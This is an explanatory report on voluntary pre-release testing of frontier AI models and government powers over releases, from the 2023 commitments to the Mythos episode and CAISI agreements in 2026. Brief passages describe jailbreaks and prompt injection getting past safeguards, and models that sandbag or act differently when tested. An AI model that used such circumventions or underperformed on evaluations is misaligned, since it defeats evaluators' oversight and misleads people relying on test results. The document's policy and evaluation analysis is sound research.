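# Voluntary pre-release testing of frontier AI models and case-by-case government intervention

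## What pre-release testing is and how a government can affect a release

Pre-release testing of an AI model means checking it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before customers or the public can use it. It applies mainly to frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. In the United States and Britain, testing is based more on agreement than on law. Since 2023, the leading developers have pledged to test their models themselves and to let government bodies run their own tests. A government can also use other means to delay, narrow or stop a release, from informal requests by phone to licensing requirements. These differ in how much legal authority they need, how much a company can learn about the decision, and what it can do to contest it.

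The definition of a frontier model doesn't fully settle which models count. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Legislators usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. These thresholds become outdated quickly. At least 30 models had passed the lower one by June 2025, and Sexton cites a projection that 239 will exceed the higher one by 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a training threshold also misses models that owe their ability to extra computation when answering. Sexton would rather define the frontier by what models can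 do and let officials update the definition, but then someone would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the testing rules covered it.

### From the end of training to general release

When training ends, the developer has the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer then tests what the model can do. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, let the developer compare it with earlier models. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers probe the model and can change tactics as they find weaknesses. Most developers test whether the model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, how skilled it is at cyberattacks, and whether it can operate or do AI research without supervision.

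The developer compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which test results require which safeguards before release. Meta's framework, in the edition that Bengio and colleagues summarise, has three risk levels. Meta may release a model rated "moderate" with suitable protections, will not release one rated "high", and stops developing one rated "critical".

The developer then adds safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model returns. It may also vet users and monitor their accounts. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several and test them by attacking the system. These attacks still succeed too often. Researchers have got past refusal training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. In another kind of attack, prompt injection, someone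 hides instructions in material the model will read. According to developers' own figures, the success rate of prompt injection fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high for attackers who had ten tries.

The company's own staff may already be using the model while it is being tested. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so pre-release tests often take place after a model is first used. In many cases the developer then releases the model in stages, starting with a small group, sometimes a list of trusted partners, and widening access as it learns what goes wrong, with general release as the last step. In practice these steps can overlap, since testers can begin on intermediate versions of a model while training continues.

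### What an outside tester needs

Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests, so governments and customers give more weight to an outside check. The value of that check depends on what the developer provides to the testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time.

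With black-box access, a tester types requests and reads the model's answers. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and retrain the model on the tester's own data. White-box access lets the tester inspect and change all of the model's internals. Testers can find more with grey-box and white-box access, because retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. But these forms of access also make it easier for a careless or dishonest tester to leak trade secrets or, in the extreme case, reconstruct parts of the model.

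Access to a version without safeguards matters a great deal when testing for dangerous abilities. If a finished model refuses to help with a biological weapon, the tester can't tell whether it could have helped, and somebody may find a way around the refusal after launch. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" model, one without the training to refuse, and for the ability to switch off the safety classifiers. Such a version is hazardous because a malicious tester could use it, for example, to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what testers do and borrowing confidentiality rules from other industries.

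Testers also need information. If they know what went into the training data, which safeguards are running and what the developer's own tests found, they can focus on the likely weak spots. Sometimes the developer gives them only an assurance. For example, OpenAI once told METR, a private evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

Time also limits what testers can do. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, another private group, and the British government's testing body had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In three weeks or less, testers can run the tests they already have and find the obvious faults, but they can seldom build new tests or repeat the ones that failed. But longer periods can delay the launch and tie up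 the developer's staff, and a model may change so much in four weeks that the testers examine a version the public never gets.

### What a test can and cannot show

A test that finds a dangerous capability is much stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into networks like that one. But Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low, because red teams often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. In some experiments, models have "sandbagged", performing worse on an evaluation than they do elsewhere. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the British testers found that low-budget evaluations can also understate what a model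 can do in a cyberattack.

Good benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers retrained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The UK government gives a similar caution about its own institute's findings in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that they come from controlled tests, "not real-world use".

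Testers typically conclude that they could not rule out a serious danger. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power have numerical limits for such decisions, but most developers' safety frameworks do not, and there is no established way to check a developer's judgement before release. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether to release a model given the same test results, so it matters whose criteria apply and whether anyone else can read them.

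### Why publishing the weights is different

A developer that keeps its model's weights private and serves the model online can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix a safeguard for every user at once, or withdraw the model. It cannot reliably do any of this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops many casual users, but copies on private computers remain. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

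Testers of an open-weight model have to consider what it could do if an attacker modified it. OpenAI did this for the gpt-oss models it published in August 2025. It retrained them for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions did not reach its "high" capability threshold. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to protect a model more durably than adding defences afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this approach resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

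Open-weight release has large benefits, including cheap access for researchers and the option of keeping sensitive data on one's own machine. But a government has to make its whole decision before release, because a later order to withdraw the model would reach only some of the copies. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so even restricting a closed model may only delay the spread of an ability.

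### The government bodies involved

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models by agreement with developers and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests models by agreement with developers for the British government.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence agency, and it also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.
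- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, and TechInformed quotes the White House's description of its head as the president's "principal advisor" on the subject.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security is the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country.

CAISI's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now gives it a longer name. According to the page, the center leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods. The link to those agencies matters because governments hold classified intelligence about threats that developers cannot see. CAISI gets $10 million a year,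 about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

CAISI and the export-control bureau are both part of the US Department of Commerce, which expects them to collaborate. A developer that volunteers for CAISI testing is therefore dealing with a department that also has compulsory powers.

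### Five ways to affect a release

The weakest way a government can affect a release is an informal request, in which an official asks a company to postpone a launch or limit who gets the model. The official needs no statutory authority and doesn't have to publish any criteria, and there is no formal decision to appeal. The company may refuse, but this can be harder than it looks because the government also buys AI products and controls exports. If developers start to wait for an approval that no law requires, the result is de facto licensing.

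Under written voluntary agreements, leading companies work with CAISI to get support in evaluating their most capable models before deployment, according to NIST. An agency can sign such an agreement under its ordinary powers to do research with industry. It gains access but no power to block the launch. The two sides agree on the criteria and need not publish them. The list of models tested may also stay private. The British government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company that objects to the arrangement cannot appeal to a tribunal, but it can withdraw.

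The government can also, as a customer, refuse to buy any model that has not passed certain tests. The company can still sell the model to other customers. Procurement law provides the authority for such a condition, and the terms normally appear in the invitation to bid. A bidder that objects can protest to the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims. NIST lists a memorandum of understanding under which CAISI supports evaluations for the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, and its USAi platform, which supplies AI tools to federal agencies.

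Export controls are binding. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence before technology goes abroad or reaches a foreign national inside the United States. The general rules and the list of controlled items are public, but the bureau can also write to a single company and tell it that a particular product now needs a licence. Appeals mostly stay inside the Commerce Department because the Act exempts these decisions from the usual statute on court review, although courts can still hear constitutional claims.

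A licence requirement created by statute would give the government the most power over a release, since releasing a model without a licence would be illegal. Only Congress could create one at the federal level, and Sexton noted in May 2026 that the federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models. Companies would still have a good deal of protection, because the agency in charge would normally have to publish its criteria as binding rules and a company denied a licence could go to court. Export controls are also powerful, but they are subject to very little outside scrutiny.

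### Notice-and-comment rulemaking

Congress often writes laws in outline and leaves the detail to an agency. The agency's rules have "the force and effect of law", according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), the research arm of Congress. Agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which makes notice-and-comment rulemaking the default method. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes this process as one of the controls Congress placed on agencies to which it delegates power.

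The agency first publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Anyone may then submit written "data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider these comments before it publishes a final rule with an explanation. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* covers at length. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, although Justia's *Notice and Comment* gives a legal minimum of 30 days. The Act does usually require a 30-day wait between the publication of a final rule and the date it takes effect.

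An agency can skip the comment period for a rule that merely interprets an existing one, or for "good cause" that it explains when it publishes the rule. The Act also exempts military and foreign-affairs functions. The main argument for using these exceptions with AI is that a rule can easily take a year, while the best models improve from month to month. This is a good reason to let officials act fast in an emergency, but a weaker reason to leave the criteria unwritten once the emergency has passed.

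Under notice and comment, an agency would settle its criteria in public before deciding about any model. It would still decide about models one at a time, as any licensing body must. A government acts without a formal process when it skips notice and comment and goes straight to the decision. Case-by-case intervention is the extreme version, in which a government decides about one company's model with no published criteria, deadline or route of appeal.

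## 2023 to March 2026: what developers promised and how far they kept it

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let the British government test new models before launch, though the agreement was not legally binding. Britain was the first country to reach such an agreement with the leading developers, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Over the next fifteen months developers made further non-binding promises to the White House, to a group of governments meeting in Britain and South Korea, and to the US institute that is now CAISI.

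In June 2023 Sunak announced that the companies had agreed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, but the promise was vague, and his own officials were still working out what it meant. They first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would soon want them too. The officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and they privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

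They also worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them. Under the compromise that followed, the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not make individual testers identify themselves. The testers would not type classified information into the models. Instead, they would ask about a harmless virus and infer from the answer how much help the model could give with a dangerous one. This secrecy rules out the logging that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

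### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the next set of promises, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for all major public releases within scope. The testing would cover a model's ability to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, conduct cyberattacks, control physical equipment and copy itself, as well as social harms such as bias.

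Each company promised to run its own tests and draw on independent experts. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story, noted that nobody had settled who would do the outside checking or hold the companies to account. The companies also promised to publish a report for every significant new release, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities so far as they could responsibly disclose them. They set no deadline for these reports and promised only to "work toward" sharing information with governments.

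The commitments do not cover what happens after a bad test. The White House's introduction described a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but none of the eight numbered commitments sets out a step a company must take to meet that duty. A developer could meet all eight even if it found that its model helped people make a biological weapon, published a suitably edited report, and then released the model.

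The promises about particular models were also narrow, applying only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this wording exempted a model slightly weaker than a rival's. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

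The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulation exists, and Wang and colleagues note that the commitments outlived the Biden administration's main order on AI. The commitments therefore still stand, at least formally, but no official is responsible for checking whether the companies keep them.

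### The testing statement at Bletchley

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and the leading developers agreed to a short text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They acknowledged that developers must rigorously assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed". Developers kept the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing". Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", especially for dangers to national security and public safety.

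The statement was closer to an intention than a commitment. It did not commit any company to hand over a particular model, or any government to test one. Governments would plan to share test results with other countries where a model was due for release, if they could do so safely. The participants did not agree on what should follow a bad result. The UK government's press release described the statement more strongly, as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models "solely with the companies".

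The statement's longest-lasting result was the British institute, which Sunak launched at the summit. Its job was to be ready to test the next generation of models, and it took over the work of a task force he had set up earlier that year.

### Seoul and the origin of safety frameworks

Developers had also begun to write down what they would do with their test results. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published outlines of their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that by August 2024 these policies shared a commitment that, as a model neared a dangerous capability,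 the developer would protect its weights better against theft and add safeguards before release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere each promised to have such a framework. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies would assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. They committed, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

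In these commitments, developers finally set out what would follow a bad test. But the developer sets the threshold, runs the test, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It involves governments and outside evaluators "as appropriate". The companies promised to tell the public how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with trusted bodies, including their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. This gave the British institute no special claim on the American developers whose models it most wanted to see.

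The companies were to publish their frameworks by the summit in France in February 2025, and more organisations had signed up by then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, so at least four of the original sixteen had not. The Seoul commitments remain in place, and the frameworks now have some legal weight because the European Union and several US states build on them.

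### The agreements of August 2024

The US institute arranged its own access to unreleased models on 29 August 2024, when it signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive "major new models" from both companies "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Its staff would study the models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks, then work with their British colleagues to suggest safety improvements to the developers.

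*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST announced no minimum period of access, no duty to publish results and no power to delay a launch. If a test went badly, the institute could tell the developer, but the developer would decide whether to launch.

The agreements outlasted the policy that produced them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order under which the institute had been created, but the institute survived, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name in February, as it turned more towards crime and national security. In May 2026, a spokesperson told Axios that the two American agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI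 testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The department had renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, and it announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI at the same time.

### The one compulsory rule

For a little over a year, American developers also had a duty to report. President Biden created it in section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), signed three days before the Bletchley testing statement. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The commerce secretary had 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing that it meant to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security,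 public health or the economy.

Until the secretary chose a better test, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities.

The reporting rules went further than any of the voluntary promises. Companies had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and what red-team tests found, even if the findings were alarming. They had to report "on an ongoing basis", which would often mean before release.

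Biden's order was less demanding about the testing itself. NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on a few subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, but a company that had run no tests had nothing to report. Section 4.2 gave no one the power to stop a release, so the decision to launch remained with the developer.

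Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report test results to the federal government. American developers went back to sharing them by voluntary agreement.

### A joint test in October 2024

In an early test under the agreements, the US and British institutes both examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The British institute had tested the original version on its own that summer.

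In a joint technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how their staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They fixed those faults and then ran the full set. For many tasks the model worked as an agent, receiving an assignment and a list of software tools and then proposing a command. The testers' software ran the command on an isolated virtual machine and sent back the output, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of time. For comparison, the institutes also tested the earlier Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They describe how long testing lasted only as a "limited period".

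NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports mostly unremarkable results. In the American tests, the upgraded model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), which is no real difference. On the British institute's own challenges, the new model solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, against 29% for the best of the others. It did somewhat better at improving other AI models, with an average score of 57% against 48%. In biology it scored well below human experts on most questions, but with specialised software it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

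The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, and most of them got past the safeguards. The British institute found it could routinely get around the safeguards too.

Both institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before the release. Anthropic released the model anyway and mentioned the joint testing in its own documentation. The institutes published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Releasing the model was not necessarily a bad decision, because other models of the time had the same weakness and poor safeguards matter less on a model that can't do much harm without them. But the institutes deliberately offered no opinion on the decision, and stated in their report that nobody should take the findings as an indication that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They also expected users to find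 more ways around the safeguards than the testers had, because users would have longer to look.

The two institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December 2024.

### Scores against the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out whether companies kept their 2023 promises. They turned the wording of the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence that it had done what it promised.

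The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

For pre-release testing, a few individual indicators matter more than the average. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming that covered every kind of risk on the White House's list. They were also the only companies to get the point for sharing information with the government, because of their August 2024 agreements with the US institute. Every company reported what its models were good at, which the market rewards anyway.

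These scores may be too low in some respects and too high in others. The companies had promised to publish their test reports but not to disclose most of their other work on the list, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without reporting it. The second explanation is fairly plausible for weight security, where a detailed account might help a thief. The average also includes firms such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, for which some of the commitments made little sense. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%. But the researchers scored leniently, giving credit for any reasonable step towards a promise even if the company also did things that worked against it.

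Wang and colleagues think the underlying problem was the design of the commitments. The White House had created no way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done, and much of the wording, such as "advancing privacy", was too loose to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that any future commitment state what evidence would satisfy it, and that companies publish a progress report, for example six months later.

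### What the safety frameworks commit developers to

The Seoul promises are easier to check in one respect, because a company mainly had to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management group, examined all twelve frameworks available in late 2025. They scored each on 65 weighted criteria taken from safety practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and a reason. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

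Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most frameworks fell well short of commitments other developers had already made.

Some of the gaps bear directly on release decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", usually without defining them in measurable terms. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many promised to develop safeguards later without saying what those safeguards would be. An outsider with one of these documents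 and a set of test results often could not predict whether the company would release the model.

The study scores developers' written frameworks, which may not match what the companies do. A developer with a thin framework could have an excellent testing team, and another could ignore an impressive framework. The scoring also involves judgement, and it gives credit for having a commitment whether or not the commitment is a good one. The standard is open to argument too. It comes from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, and it expects a very young industry to match industries that have learned from decades of accidents. The authors accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers are careless, but much better evidence that their frameworks, as written in 2025, gave outsiders little to hold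 them to.

### Late and missing test reports

The promise to publish a report with each significant release is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a report was published. In spring 2025, the report was missing in two prominent cases.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in late March 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model's tests and limitations. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the launch. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company said it was keeping them.

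OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said that none would follow because the model was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's answer fits the wording of its promise reasonably well. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those that already existed, and the company marketed GPT-4.1 mainly as a better tool for programmers. Google's answer fits less well. The companies had promised reports for "all new significant model public releases", with no exception for experimental ones, and the public was already using the model. But they had never said when a report was due. A company that published three weeks or three months after release could still claim to have kept its word, although the people who most needed the report were those deciding whether to use the model in its first weeks.

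### Clauses that let a developer change its mind

The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", but a company that changes its approach must publicly announce the change and give its reasons. A clause like this was probably unavoidable, because in 2024 nobody knew how to measure many of these risks. A developer that could not correct a badly chosen threshold might have been stuck with a useless one, or might never have signed.

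A developer can also weaken a promise by the same procedure it uses to improve one. Stelling and colleagues found cases in which a new edition was vaguer or less demanding than the old one, without a clear justification. Unless the company published a list of changes, few outsiders would notice, because they would have to compare the two editions line by line.

A more controversial kind of clause depends on what competitors do. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy had included a similar clause since 2024, under which Anthropic might lower its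 required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

The reasoning is sound for a single developer. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, keeping a second model off the market protects few people, and the more careful developer loses customers and influence to the less careful one. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to a rival's latest release, so the whole industry's standard can sink to that of its least careful member. Stelling and colleagues raise this worry about the several companies that measure risk relative to their competitors. The clause also leaves the developer to decide whether a rival's model is dangerous enough and its safeguards weak enough to trigger it, and the developer makes that decision when it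 most wants to launch.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote its policy, dropping its promise to hold back a model, on its own if necessary, when it could not put the required safeguards in place. It argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had written one of the earliest frameworks and had the highest score in the December 2025 study, so this was a significant retreat from the idea that a company could bind itself. Several developers changed their policies again later in 2026.

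### What governments gained without a law

The best argument for the voluntary approach is that it quickly gave governments access to models for testing. Sunak asked for access in May 2023. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release, according to TIME. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant new risks. Britain passed no binding rules over the same period. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised them for the most powerful developers, but six months later it had not brought any to Parliament.

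Access also built expertise that a government could hardly have gained otherwise. The institute hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and published a testing tool that businesses and other governments adopted. Its leaders, Jade Leung and Oliver Ilott, argued that this work gives governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene". That seems right, because a legislature writing testing rules in 2023 would have been guessing at what to test for, and an agency without its own testers would have had to take the developers' word for the results.

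Voluntary testing made the institute dependent on the companies. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the developers, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The institute often does not publish its results or say whether a developer acted on them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the testing has made any model safer. It cites security and intellectual property, which are real concerns, but the secrecy also suits the developers.

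Companies could also withhold the access they had given. News Times' *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. That September Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing of a successor, Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government, which had no legal power to demand access to Mythos 5.1, replied that it was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's newest model the week before.

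## April to 2 June 2026: from Anthropic's Mythos to an executive order

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had little interest in reviewing AI models before release. It had revoked Biden's reporting rules on its first day. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety". Yet on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The main reason was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and considered too good at breaking into software to release to the public. As Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) points out, OpenAI soon matched Mythos, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up.

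### Mythos and its limited release

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's overall strength in coding and reasoning, which suggests that other developers' general-purpose models would gain it too as they improved.

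Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos to find thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

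These were the company's own results, and a developer gains from having an impressive model. But outsiders could check the three examples, because the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known the details, and promised to publish those details once the flaws were fixed.

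Although no law required it to, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and gave it to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic hoped to release models of this strength widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

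Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials, and the government soon took the danger seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms, according to Fortune (2026). The NSA began using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, even though the Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon had done so after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were trying to get Mythos to more agencies.

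The government was already intervening case by case in access to models before it had any written process for reviewing them. When Anthropic wanted to widen access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. It also said it was worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers as well, which Anthropic denied. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites press reports that the White House blocked the expansion, and calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. He adds that officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and UK AISI had found it almost as capable. On 2 June Anthropic said it had given access to another 150 organisations.

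### The CAISI agreements of May

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. MeriTalk notes that CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements brought the total to five developers, not including Meta.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release and do research with the developers. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. As in 2024, NIST mentioned no power to delay a launch. It expected the findings to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

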